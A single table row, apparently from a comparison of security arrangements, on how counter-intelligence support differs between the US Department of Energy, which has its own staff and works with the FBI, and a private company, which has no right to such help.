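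| Counter-intelligence support | DOE has its own counter-intelligence staff and works with the FBI | Yes, if the agencies agree | The company has no right to the help and may distrust it |
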